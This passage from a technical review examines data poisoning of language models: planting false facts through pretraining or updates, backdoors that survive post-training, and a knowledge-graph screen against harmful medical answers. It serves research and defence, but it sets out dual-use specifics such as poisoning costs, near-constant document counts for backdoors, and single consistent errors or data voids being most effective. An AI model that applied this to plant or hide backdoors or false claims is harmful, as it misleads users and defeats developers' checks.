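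TechSpot also quotes their estimate that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, costing under $100, to poison Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The estimate uses a fixed poison rate of 0.001%, and so assumes that the number of poisoned articles must grow with the corpus. Later backdoor experiments (described in the section on model size) found that a nearly constant number of documents was enough.

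### A screen for harmful medical answers

As a defence, Alber and colleagues built a screen that checks what a model writes and leaves the model itself unchanged. It compares each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. Theirs holds 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relations, which software had collected from PubMed. The check has three steps:

1. GPT-4 breaks the answer down into statements of the form "aspirin – may treat – headache".
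2. A smaller language model finds the nearest concepts and relation in the graph, so that "lung cancer" also matches "lung carcinoma".
3. The screen marks a statement as false if the graph does not contain it. For negative statements it reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph contains no entry that says aspirin treats it.

The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages in the test, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 85.7%, and overall accuracy was 78.1%. The screen would probably perform worse in use. These figures imply that about 70% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only one passage in ten were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 85% of the passages it flagged would be harmless.

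The third step has another drawback if the developer keeps updating the model. The screen treats anything missing from the graph as false, so it would also flag a correct finding published last month until somebody added it to the graph.

### Findings since 2025

Since those two studies, newer experiments have extended the work on backdoors more than the work on false claims. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors in models that translate requests into computer commands. The base models rarely produced the planted output, because they had not yet learned the chat format the agent would use. The backdoor emerged once supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught them that format. Direct preference optimization then left it essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning weakened it modestly at most. This happened at both 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A developer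 who tested only the base model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

The success rates in that work count the best of 32 attempts, so they are higher than a single attempt would achieve. Poisoned text that stated the link between trigger and output worked much better than text that demonstrated it. On ordinary requests without the trigger, the models produced the planted output in at most 0.06% of samples.

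Clean post-training does remove some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoned SFT installed a backdoor in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time until clean DPO deactivated it. This experiment and the pre-training one differ in the planted behaviour, the training data and the measure of success, so comparing them doesn't show whether a backdoor from pre-training is harder to remove than one from fine-tuning. Together with the result of Hubinger and colleagues, the two experiments suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends on the details of the attack.

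In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour in a model during pre-training, using text that never contained that behaviour. They propose the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that somebody trained on their data. An attacker could use the same method, and a developer who searched the corpus for the harmful behaviour would not find it.

### One corpus, random order and no earlier model

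Zhang and colleagues, like Alber and colleagues, simulated an attacker who gets one chance to place text in a corpus that the developer then trains on once. Both groups also designed their experiments so that timing would play no role. Zhang and colleagues scattered their chats at random. Alber and colleagues drew fake articles at the same average rate throughout training, and kept the learning rate of the smaller models flat after a short warm-up, so that early and late articles had a similar influence. These choices suit a static run, but they mean that neither experiment can show whether false text has more effect when it arrives last.

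Neither group started with a model that already knew the facts. In a static run, a false claim about Everest competes with true statements that the model reads in the same weeks, but it doesn't have to displace an answer that a finished model already gives. The researchers compared two separately trained models, one with poison and one without, so they had no earlier finished version whose answers they could check for changes.

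Zhang and colleagues warn that training from random weights may differ considerably from fine-tuning a trained model, so they did not rely on simulated attacks. For the same reason, a dose of 0.001% in a run of 100 billion tokens can't be used to predict the dose that an update would need. Existing knowledge might make a model harder to mislead, while the late arrival of the poison might make it easier. Churina and colleagues distinguish their work from the earlier experiments because they started from models that had already finished pre-training.

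## Experiments that poison an update

*Layer of Truth*, by Churina and colleagues, is the most direct test of a poisoned update so far, because they further trained finished language models on false statements about everyday facts. They published it in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. In both versions, more false text leads to more false answers, but the rates differ so much that the conclusion depends on the version.

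### Fifty-two facts in five styles

The group took its idea from the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more after hearing it repeatedly. The comparison is loose, because next-token training is designed to raise the probability of any repeated sentence. Most of the questions come from a general knowledge list that psychologists use to study this effect, and the group added some from mathematics, chemistry and translation. GPT-5 generated a wrong but plausible answer to each question, and a researcher checked it. For example, the wrong answer was "okapi" for the striped relative of the horse and 8 for the square root of 49.

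They then turned the answers into short texts in the style of social media, news, forums, encyclopedias and academic writing, and removed near-duplicates. The full dataset covers 212 facts, but they trained on only 52 to save money.

The experiments used four models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The share of false texts was 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. Each training step used four sequences of up to 256 tokens, or up to 1,024 tokens, and the learning rate peaked at 0.0001. The runs of the 3-billion-parameter model lasted between 11,310 and 11,800 steps, or up to about 12 million tokens. If each sequence held one text and every fact came up equally often, the model read roughly 900 texts about each fact. About 90 of those were false even when the false share was 10%, so the phrase "minimal exposure" in the abstract of the first version understates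 the amount.

Some of the planted answers are not clearly false. One question asks for the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth, with "puck" as the true answer and "ball" as the false one. The sample news text announces a street hockey tournament, where a ball is the right equipment. Another question asks for the name of a severe headache that returns periodically, with "migraine" as the true answer and "cluster headache" as the false one, but the description also fits cluster headaches fairly well.

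ΔLL, the group's measure of which answer a model prefers, adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of each answer. The year of John F. Kennedy's assassination, 1963 with 1965 as the planted answer, shows how this works. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so both answers begin with 1, 9 and 6. These three tokens add the same amount to both sums and cancel out. Suppose that after "196" a model gives the digit 3 a probability of 0.80 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.05. Then

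ΔLL = log 0.80 − log 0.05 ≈ 2.8.

An update that makes 5 the more probable last digit turns ΔLL negative. (The probabilities are invented for the example.)

### How often the planted answers won

For their main result, Churina and colleagues had the models write answers and classified each one as true, planted or ambiguous. "Ambiguous" covers everything else, including evasions and wrong answers that nobody planted.

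| False share | Planted answers, revised version | Planted answers, first version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 21–28% |
| 50% | 27–33% | Over 60% for most models |
| 90–100% | Over 55% | 79–91% |

In the revised version, the share of ambiguous answers stayed roughly steady as the false share rose, so planted answers mostly replaced true ones. At a false share of 10%, the 3-billion-parameter model gave 64% true, 8% planted and 28% ambiguous answers.

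With 52 questions, 8% is about four answers, and a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Differences of a few points between model sizes therefore mean little. The increase from one false share to the next is much larger and appears in both versions.

It is harder to say how much of the lowest rate is due to poison, because small models get some of these questions wrong anyway and may sometimes give the planted answer without having been trained on it. The group trained one 3-billion-parameter model on unpoisoned text, but they describe it as a control for benchmark scores, not for the rate of planted answers.

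The version matters most at a false share of 50%, where a model reads equal numbers of true and false texts. In the revised figures, about 30% of answers are planted and perhaps 40% are true, so the model still gives the true answer slightly more often, possibly because of what it learned in its first run. In the first version, it gave the planted answer about two times in three.

A change in scoring most likely explains the difference. The training seems to be the same, since both versions analyse a poisoned checkpoint from step 11,610. Both also print ten answers to differently worded questions about the puck, each taken from the first checkpoint at which the group counted the answer as poisoned. Only five of the ten mention a ball. Three correctly describe a hard rubber disc, one is "disc", chosen from a list of options, and one is "done and dusted. Time to celebrate." Before any training,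 the model had already answered three of the ten questions wrongly, with answers including "hockey stick" and the number 42.

If the group first scored all its answers this generously, the flip rates would have been too high. A stricter count would move many of these answers into the ambiguous category, and a description of a hard rubber disc might even count as true. The figures for the 3-billion-parameter model at a false share of 10% fit this explanation. In the first version, about 21% of its answers were planted and 35% ambiguous, which leaves 44% true, compared with 64% after the revision. The printed examples don't prove this explanation, but the revised rates are safer to use.

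The printed examples also weaken a claim about wording. Churina and colleagues write that, in the puck example, answers to fill-in-the-blank prompts, requests for structured output and questions beginning "As of today" flipped at a false share of only 10%, while answers to plain questions did not flip until 100%. But the printed answers to the fill-in-the-blank prompt and the "As of today" question are two of the three that describe a disc, and the request for structured output produced the line about celebrating. These answers show that the model had become worse at following the format, not that it believed hockey players hit a ball.

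Two figures in the revised paper also need correcting. The abstract reports high flip rates at false shares of 50–100%, but in the body the rate at 50% is only about half the rate at 90–100%. The paper also equates 1,000 steps with about 100,000 tokens, but at 1,024 tokens per step the total is about a million.

Some answers flipped within 100,000 tokens. After 100 training steps with half of the texts false, the 3-billion-parameter model named the Lusitania as the "unsinkable" ship that sank on its maiden voyage in 1912. By then it had trained on an average of only about eight texts per fact. However, the researchers selected this example for publication and do not show the model's answer before training.

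### Which layers changed

A model such as Qwen processes a prompt in a series of layers, 36 in the 3-billion-parameter version. Each token has a list of numbers, called its hidden state, which every layer adjusts. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have answered if it had stopped there.

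At each layer ℓ, Churina and colleagues computed

Δℓ = logitℓ(first token of the true answer) − logitℓ(first token of the false answer)

and averaged it over the 52 questions. At the final layer, a difference of 3 means that the true answer's first token is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the false one's. The table shows the final layer of the 3-billion-parameter model at the end of training.

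| False share | Mean difference at the final layer | Equivalent odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about +3 to +4 | 20 to 55 to 1 for the true answer |
| 50% | −1.5 | 4.5 to 1 for the false answer |
| 90% | −4.5 | 90 to 1 for the false answer |
| 100% | −7.3 | about 1,500 to 1 for the false answer |

At a false share of 100%, most of this change came early. The mean was +0.5 after 100 steps and −4.8 after 1,161, a tenth of the way through. At 50%, the mean had fallen only to −0.6 by the halfway point. Individual questions also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6 at 100%. A few strongly reversed questions can pull an average below zero, which may explain why the mean at 50% favours the false answers although the model wrote true ones more often.

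In all three runs with a false share of at least 50%, the averages stay close to zero through most of the network and become clearly negative only in roughly the last ten layers. In one example, the group planted "tiger" as the answer to which animal runs fastest. The poisoned model still favours the cheetah up to about layer 28, then switches to the tiger and ends at −11.5, compared with +4.5 for an early checkpoint. Churina and colleagues conclude that the poison leaves the stored knowledge largely intact and damages the late layers that select an answer.

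The reversal in the last layers is real, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge survives in earlier layers. In the early checkpoint, which the group treats as healthy, the middle-layer averages are also close to zero, peaking at +0.54, so the lens shows hardly any preference there in either model. This may be partly because the matrix is made for the final layer's hidden states and can give misleading results on earlier ones.

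The cheetah example has a different problem at its starting point. The group reports a difference of +18 at the embedding layer, before any processing, and takes this as a sign that the question has already activated the right knowledge. But at that layer, the hidden state at the end of the prompt contains only the last token, perhaps a question mark. It has no information about animals or speed yet, so the +18 must come from an accidental similarity between tokens.

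The first-token difference is also uninformative when both answers begin with the same token. For 1963 and 1965, the first token is the digit 1, so the difference is zero at every layer, whichever year the model has learned. ΔLL avoids this problem because it covers the whole answer.

The "healthy" checkpoint had also been trained on poisoned data for 100 steps, and the Lusitania answer comes from step 100 of another run. Some beliefs may therefore have shifted before the baseline. Churina and colleagues report that the average changed by about 16 logits at 100% poisoned data, but the means they give (+0.5 and −7.3) differ by only about 8, and the figure of 16 matches only the cheetah question.

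The revised paper also measures how similar the hidden states of clean and poisoned checkpoints are at each layer. Similarity drops sharply in the earliest and last layers, while the middle layers change less. The early drop is largest at a false share of 100%, which suggests that poisoning affects more than the last layers.

### Copying a healthy state into a poisoned model

The logit lens only observes the model. Activation patching intervenes in it, and works as follows:

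1. Run the same question through a healthy and a poisoned checkpoint.
2. Copy the hidden state from one layer of the healthy run into the same layer of the poisoned run.
3. Let the poisoned model finish from there, and check whether its preference moves back towards the true answer.

Churina and colleagues patched single layers and groups of three neighbouring layers, which restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. In those cases, the later layers of the poisoned model could still produce the truth when they received an uncorrupted input, so the poison had not overwritten everything.

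A rescue from a patch in an early layer would be more informative than one from a late layer, because most of the poisoned network would still have to process the copied state. Near the end of the network, the copied state already contains most of the healthy model's answer, so a rescue is almost guaranteed. The method needs a healthy checkpoint to copy from, so it helps locate damage but does not repair a model.

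The group also found that patching raised scores less on questions where the model already leaned towards the truth. In the smallest model, the correlation between the original score and the gain was −0.58 over the 52 questions. They took this to mean that strong beliefs respond less to patching. It could equally be an effect of arithmetic, since the gain is the new score minus the original score, and a question that starts very low has more room to rise.

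### Invented reasons for false answers

In another test, Churina and colleagues gave the poisoned models their own false answers and asked for an explanation. Early checkpoints often explained them fluently. The largest model wrote that helium has the atomic number 4 because its nucleus contains 4 protons (it has 2), and that five times six is 25 because one adds 5 to itself six times. Many later checkpoints kept the false answer but could no longer explain it. Asked about the capital of France, the 3-billion-parameter model answered "Marseille" and then asked for restaurant tips in the style of a travel forum post.

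The group takes the fluent explanations as evidence that the models had absorbed the falsehoods deeply. But the prompt contains the false answer and an instruction to defend it, which many unpoisoned models would also follow. Without the same test on an unpoisoned model, the explanations show only that a false answer and a fluent justification can occur together. The later breakdown probably has more to do with the narrowness of the corpus than with its falsehoods, because a model trained on little except short posts about 52 topics will start to write like them.

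Security tests of two poisoned models support the same conclusion. The group ran garak, an open-source tool that tries attacks on language models, before and after poisoning. The 3-billion-parameter model's pass rate rose from 13% to 87% on requests to write malware, but fell from 24% to 4% on a well-known family of jailbreak prompts. The higher malware score does not necessarily mean the model became safer, because a model that answers everything with small talk cannot write malware.

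### Losses on other tests

The group also tested whether false facts damage other abilities. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and BBEH Logic is a set of logic problems. The table gives the range of average scores across the four shares of false facts, and the change in the unpoisoned control.

| Test and model | Before training | After poisoned training | Change in poisoned runs | Change in unpoisoned control |
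|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, 3 billion | 0.529 | 0.367–0.408 | −0.12 to −0.16 | −0.15 to −0.17 at later checkpoints |
| HellaSwag, 7 billion | 0.579 | 0.309–0.365 | −0.21 to −0.27 | No control |
| BBEH Logic, 3 billion | 0.860 | 0.790–0.809 | −0.05 to −0.07 | −0.12 to +0.04 |
| BBEH Logic, 7 billion | 0.472 | 0.733–0.814 | +0.26 to +0.34 | No control |

The poison explains little of the loss on HellaSwag in the experiments by Churina and colleagues, although they blame it and describe the decline in their control as much milder. In their own results, the control lost 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints and the worst checkpoints of the poisoned runs lost 0.17 to 0.18, so the poison can account for a difference of one or two hundredths at most. The loss also does not grow with the share of false texts. At 10% the 3-billion-parameter model lost 0.15 on average, and at 100% it lost 0.12,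 although the averages for the high shares include some very early checkpoints. The loss probably comes from long training on a very narrow set of texts, whether true or false. Tian and Rizoiu used matched controls and came to a similar conclusion about a different benchmark.

The larger model's HellaSwag score fell more, but without a control model of that size, it is unclear how much of the drop the false content caused.

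The same gap makes the larger model's surprising gain in logic hard to interpret. The group suggests that poisoning reduces interference from meaning and so lets the model reason formally. But before the poisoned training, it scored little more than half as high as the smaller model, which is odd for two models of the same family. Perhaps it answered in a form that the test did not accept, and any further training would have corrected this. The gain also appeared when only 10% of the texts were false. An unpoisoned run of the 7-billion-parameter model would show whether poisoning caused the gain.

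The paper's statistical tests do not help here. They treat seven or eight checkpoints from one run as independent samples, although successive checkpoints resemble one another. The resulting low p-values cannot separate the effect of poison from the effect of further training.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed, even in runs where more than half of the answers about the 52 facts had become false. The scores started at only about 0.25, so they had little room to fall.

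### An update about nothing else

The corpus contained only statements about the tested facts, so its poison rate equaled the share of those statements that were false. No developer would publish an update trained on such a corpus.

The 12 million tokens of false text would make up 0.012% of an update of 100 billion tokens, the smallest size in the recipe of Parmar and colleagues. That poison rate is within the range that researchers have tested in initial training runs. However, the experiment leaves out everything else that a real update would teach the model at the same time.

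The size of the training steps makes this difference larger. The NVIDIA run used 4.7 million tokens per step, so the whole corpus would fill fewer than three of its steps. Churina and colleagues adjusted the weights more than 11,000 times, each time using four short texts about their chosen facts. In a large update, a false sentence shares each step with millions of unrelated tokens. It is unclear whether this would lower the flip rates, or by how much.

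The first version also compares learning rates on the smallest model. At 0.0005 the model learned the texts quickly and then levelled off, while at 0.000005 it did not reach the same level in one pass through the corpus. The group chose 0.0001 because it gave stable results. A developer who runs updates at a much lower rate might therefore see fewer flips from the same texts, but the model might also learn less from new facts.

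In a 2025 workshop abstract, Churina and colleagues describe further experiments from the same study. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, before and after the updates, partly to measure whether clean data reverses the flips. They also list runs that trained only small added components, called adapters, and kept the original weights fixed. Neither full version of the paper reports results from these experiments.

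### One wrong detail in otherwise true text

In a related experiment, reported in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) changed a single detail in otherwise accurate articles. In a text about the chip company Nvidia, for example, they changed the founding year from 1993 to 1990, the headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento, or the founder from Jensen Huang to Lisa Su, who runs a competitor. They reworded, shortened and expanded the texts and converted them into questions and answers, keeping the same change in every version. They then fine-tuned models with LoRA, a common type of adapter.

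Tian and Rizoiu cite this work, together with that of Churina and colleagues, as evidence that false documents can corrupt facts during continued training. The work does involve continued training, but its method is closer to supervised fine-tuning than to CPT. The main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was already a finished assistant and was then trained on questions paired with wrong answers. An outsider who plants articles on the web usually cannot insert such pairs directly.

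The experiment compares ten pairs of topics from the same field, one well known and one obscure. Nvidia's partner, for instance, is Lattice Semiconductor, a much smaller chip company. The group ranked topics by Google searches and Wikipedia page views. After fine-tuning, they repeatedly asked about the changed detail and calculated

ΔE = (wrong answers ÷ all answers) − error rate before the attack.

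With 200 poisoned samples, the error rate rose by 34.9 percentage points for well-known topics and by 53.6 points for obscure ones. The 54.6% in the abstract seems to be a relative figure, since 53.6 is about 54% larger than 34.9. The error rate includes every wrong answer, not only the planted ones. The baseline is the model before fine-tuning rather than a matched control fine-tuned on the correct pairs, so part of the increase may be errors that any such fine-tuning causes.

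Peng and colleagues also mixed the poison with ordinary text, which *Layer of Truth* did not do. They used 49 or 99 parts of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to one part of poison. The attack still worked, and obscure topics remained more vulnerable. The added text probably weakened the effect, since the chart of these runs ends at an error increase of 40%, while the charts without added text go up to 80%.

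This dilution reduces the poison rate to 1% or 2% but hardly changes the false share. Most of the WikiText articles presumably have nothing to do with the ten pairs of topics, so nearly every statement about a changed detail is still false. Churina and colleagues varied the false share but added no other text. Neither experiment tests a small amount of false text that competes with both true statements about the same fact and a large amount of unrelated material.

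Consistency made the attack stronger. Peng and colleagues compared their samples with texts that had random errors in several places, and with texts that combined the planted error with other noise. At a dilution of 99 to 1, the consistent samples raised the error rate for well-known topics by 32.8% more than random errors did and by 25.4% more than the noisy texts. For obscure topics the advantages were 65.4% and 53.3%. (All four are relative figures.)

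Their explanation treats a layer of the network as a matrix W that turns a key k, such as "Nvidia's founding year", into a value v. One training step of size γ on a false value moves the output for that key by

γ‖k‖²(v − Wk).

If every sample contains the same false value, each step moves the output in the same direction, whereas random errors push it in different directions and largely cancel out. The formula describes a simplified linear layer, so it makes the result plausible but does not prove that this happens inside Llama.

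The group also reports that the attacks damaged smaller models more than larger ones, and compressed models more than their originals. Pruning, which removes weights, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, increased the damage by 17.6% for well-known topics and 25.5% for obscure ones. Simultaneous attacks on related topics reinforced one another, especially when the topics were well known.

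This poisoning barely changed scores on general benchmarks. After 250 samples about well-known topics, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 67.1, and the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 81.8 to 80.2. The poisoned models of Churina and colleagues lost far more on HellaSwag, but they were trained for thousands of steps, and all of their weights could change.

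The two groups disagree about which facts are most at risk. Peng and colleagues find that well-known facts are harder to corrupt. In the first version of their paper, Churina and colleagues report that common facts, such as the fastest animal or the golf term for one under par, flipped most easily, while more specialised ones stayed stable. However, their stable examples include the word for a doctor who operates on people, and "surgeon" is a common word. They seem to have inferred the pattern from a handful of questions, and the plausibility of the wrong answer, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal, may matter as much as how common the fact is. Peng and colleagues measured popularity and compared topics from the same field, so their result is stronger. Many claims in an update concern recent events that the model has read little about, which makes them more like a lesser-known fact, such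 as the founding year of Lattice Semiconductor, than a well-known one, such as the founding year of Nvidia.

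## Why an update can outweigh what the first run taught

A language model may read a well-known fact many thousands of times during its first run, yet several hundred false texts in an update can reverse its answer. The way next-token training changes the weights explains much of this. How much a sentence changes them depends on the probability the model currently gives the answer, and the weights don't record how many documents supported it earlier.

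### Two competing answers

The model below is a simplification for illustration and does not come from any of the cited papers. Suppose that a language model can complete a statement about one fact with only two answers, one true and one false, and that it has a score for each. Let δ be the true answer's score minus the false one's. This is the log-odds of true over false, and for answers of a single token it equals ΔLL. The logistic function σ turns it into the probability of the true answer:

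σ(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)).

Let η be the step size. Training on a true statement raises the true answer's score by η(1 − σ(δ)) and lowers the false one's by the same amount, so δ rises by 2η(1 − σ(δ)). Training on a false statement lowers δ by 2ησ(δ). If a share ρ of the statements is false, the expected change per step (one step being one statement about the fact) is

(1 − ρ) · 2η(1 − σ(δ)) − ρ · 2ησ(δ) = 2η[(1 − ρ) − σ(δ)].

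If the language model gives the true answer a probability of 99%, training on a false statement moves δ 99 times as far as training on a true one, because less probable answers produce larger corrections. High confidence therefore delays a flip, since δ has further to fall, but does not prevent it.

On average δ stops moving once σ(δ) = 1 − ρ, which means

δ = ln((1 − ρ) / ρ).

This result does not depend on the step size or the starting value, which affect only how long δ takes to reach it. The table compares the result with the averages that Churina and colleagues measured at the final layer of their 3-billion-parameter model.

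| False share | δ in the two-answer model | Measured mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.2 | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | −2.2 | −4.5 |
| 100% | Falls without limit | −7.3 |

The measured values follow the predicted order but are further apart. At 10% the language model favoured the truth more strongly than the formula predicts, perhaps because it still had some of its earlier knowledge. At 90% it shifted about twice as far towards the falsehoods as predicted. This may be because the training texts were posts and articles while the test used questions, so a model could match the frequencies in its training text and still give lopsided answers to questions. At 100% the median was −9.75, so the typical fact had shifted even further than the mean suggests.

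The formula predicts the course of the 100% run more accurately. Once δ is well below zero, the model already gives the false answer a high probability, so each step moves δ less and δ falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Fitted to the measured means after 100 and 1,161 training steps, the two-answer model predicts a final mean, after 11,610 steps, of −7.2 with a constant learning rate, or about −6.5 with the falling rate that Churina and colleagues used. Some of the agreement with the measured final mean must be luck, because the means cover 52 different questions and the training algorithm rescales its steps in ways the formula doesn't account for.

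### Why a steady drift can look like a sudden flip

Suppose a language model starts at δ = 8, where it gives the true answer a probability of 99.97%, and then trains only on false statements, with 2η = 0.01 (an invented value). At first δ falls by almost exactly 0.01 per step, and it crosses zero after about 900 steps.

| Steps | δ | Probability of the true answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 99.97% | True |
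| 400 | 4.0 | 98% | True |
| 700 | 1.3 | 78% | True |
| 900 | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 1,300 | −1.3 | 21% | False |
| 2,000 | −2.3 | 9% | False |

Anyone who records only the sign of δ sees no change for 900 steps and then a flip. Even the probability of the true answer barely changes over the first 400 steps, although the lead has halved by then.

Churina and colleagues describe long plateaus followed by rapid transitions, and conclude that a falsehood stays latent until the model's exposure to it passes a critical threshold. The worked example produces a similar pattern without a threshold. Churina and colleagues also evaluated the model only about every 1,160 steps, except for some extra early checkpoints, so a change that took several hundred steps could look like a jump between two points. A real threshold is still possible. In the two-answer model, facts with different starting values cross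 zero at different times, so the model would not explain many facts flipping at once unless they all crossed between the same two evaluations. Plots of ΔLL for individual facts, with closely spaced checkpoints, would help to show whether there is a threshold.

### The same false sentences in a first run and in an update

Suppose a first run contains 100,000 true statements of a fact and 1,000 false ones. If training converges, δ, the log-odds of the true answer over the false one, settles at ln(100,000 / 1,000), or about 4.6, and the model gives the true answer a probability of 99%.

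Now imagine that the 1,000 false statements arrive in an update instead, along with only 500 true ones. Two-thirds of the current statements are false, so δ moves towards ln(500 / 1,000), or about −0.7, which is a probability of 33% for the true answer. The 100,000 earlier statements no longer pull it back. They set the starting value, and that is all. (All these counts are invented.)

A real update may end before δ gets that far. Starting from 4.6 with 2η = 0.01, the 1,500 statements would bring δ to about −0.5, crossing zero after roughly 1,000 of them. With 2η = 0.001, δ would still be about 3.6 at the end of the update, and an evaluator who counted flips would find none. The false share sets the target δ moves toward, while the step size and the number of statements determine how close it gets. If the developer mixes in old data containing 1,000 more true statements, the target changes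 to ln(1,500 / 1,000), or +0.4.

The poison rate does not appear in this calculation. It is better suited to measuring general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models, one poisoned and one clean, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate and the exponent a shifted with model size and training progress. This result describes a model's average quality, which could stay almost the same even if its answer to one question reversed.

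### A trigger has no true statements against it

A backdoor's trigger is normally a string that appears only in the poisoned documents, so every document that contains it supports the attacker's output. Adding clean text to the corpus does not change this, because it adds no examples of the trigger followed by a normal reply. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more for backdoors than their share of the corpus.

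Unlike a backdoor, a false claim about the capital of France has to outweigh the statements that name Paris, and a larger corpus normally contains more of them. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to the number needed to change a fact, whether in a first run or in an update.

The contrast between triggers and false claims is less sharp in practice. All ordinary text trains a model to continue coherently, which weakly counteracts a backdoor that produces gibberish. Almost no true statements contradict a false claim that fills a data void, so it behaves much more like a trigger than like a false claim about the capital of France.

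### How models pick up and lose a new fact

Real models forget facts when the training text does not mention them, whereas δ in the two-answer model stays constant. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this forgetting by resuming the training of OLMo models from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They wrote short passages about invented people, places and governments, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the normal training batches. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in identical wording or as paraphrases, and others appeared once. After every step, they measured the log-probability of key phrases from the passages.

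Each time the model read a passage, the log-probability jumped within a few dozen steps and then sank again. With repeated exposure, the gains accumulated faster than they faded. Each passage took up part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048, so a claim can have an effect even when it shares a training step with many other texts. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch to 128 sequences, each exposure had a larger effect, but the model also forgot faster. Results from tiny batches, such as those of Churina and colleagues, who trained on four texts at a time, may therefore overstate the effect of one false sentence in a large update and understate how long that effect lasts.

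A checkpoint that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned a new passage about as readily as one that had trained on 170 billion, even when the researchers set the same learning rate for both. The additional training thus did not make the model noticeably more resistant to new claims. But the passages were fictional and contradicted nothing the model had already learned, so the experiment did not test whether having learned the true answer makes a model slower to learn a false one.

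Forgetting was fast at first and then slow. If R is the part of the gain that remains, it fell by about

a · log(t₂ / t₁)

between steps t₁ and t₂ after the last exposure, where a is a constant. The model therefore lost about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as it would between steps 1,000 and 10,000. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is a logarithmic decline.) The last checkpoint forgot identical passages more slowly than the earlier ones did, and this difference disappeared when all three used the same learning rate.

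They infer that a model never learns a fact if mentions of it are too far apart, because the model forgets each one before the next arrives. They estimated the longest useful interval by extending the forgetting curves and did not observe it directly, but it suggests another way updates favour an attacker. If 1,000 false sentences were spread evenly over the 8 trillion tokens of NVIDIA's first run, one would come up about every 1,700 steps. In an update of 100 billion tokens with steps of the same size, one would come up every 21 steps. True statements in the update would be closer together too, so this helps an attacker most with claims that nobody else writes about.

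Rewording a passage generally slowed forgetting. At the earliest checkpoint, the constant a was 0.26 for passages repeated word for word and 0.20 for paraphrased ones, measured on sentences from the passages. At the last checkpoint, the values were 0.20 and 0.18, and on questions that combined several sentences, the model forgot the paraphrased passages slightly faster. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about the role of repetition.

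Wording had a much larger effect on whether a model could use a new fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one after another. Most conflicted with what the model had already learned, such as one about a metal that melts when cooled. In one version of the experiment, they trained the model on the same statement of each fact in two formats, and in the other, on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

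A model trained on one fact as a repeated statement could often recite the fact but could not apply it. Raising the number of training steps to 192 did not consistently help, so the number of exposures alone does not explain the difference between repeated statements and varied examples. After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if every fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46% if every fact had been taught with varied examples.

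In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues separated the effect of a fact's own training text from the effect of the text used for later facts. They taught the model one fact and then ten others. When the ten were taught through repeated statements, the model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly. When they were taught through varied examples, it answered 44–48% correctly. The wording of the first fact made no clear difference.

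If this carries over to updates, whether a planted claim survives depends heavily on text the attacker does not control. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA adapters and with the loss computed only on the answers, so it is closer to the work of Peng and colleagues than to an actual update. The training also left a trace even when the model's answers failed. Among facts for which the model failed every question after training on repeated statements, a typical fact kept 69% of the gain in the log-probability of its statement.

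### Late text counts for more while the learning rate is still high

The two-answer model has a fixed step size, but developers change the learning rate throughout training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that planting a backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo by fine-tuning took 20 poisoned samples at one learning rate and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. The experiment planted a backdoor rather than a fact, but the result is consistent with the role of η in the formula.

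Training data seen last has an advantage only if the learning rate has not yet dropped too far. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured finished models' loss on every batch from their own training. A model should do best on the batches that most influenced its final weights. Loss was usually lowest on batches from late in training, but not from the very end.

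Their explanation starts from AdamW, the standard training algorithm, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step (weight decay) before adding the new adjustment. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of all the adjustments. With λ as the strength of weight decay and ηᵢ as the learning rate at step i, step i counts for

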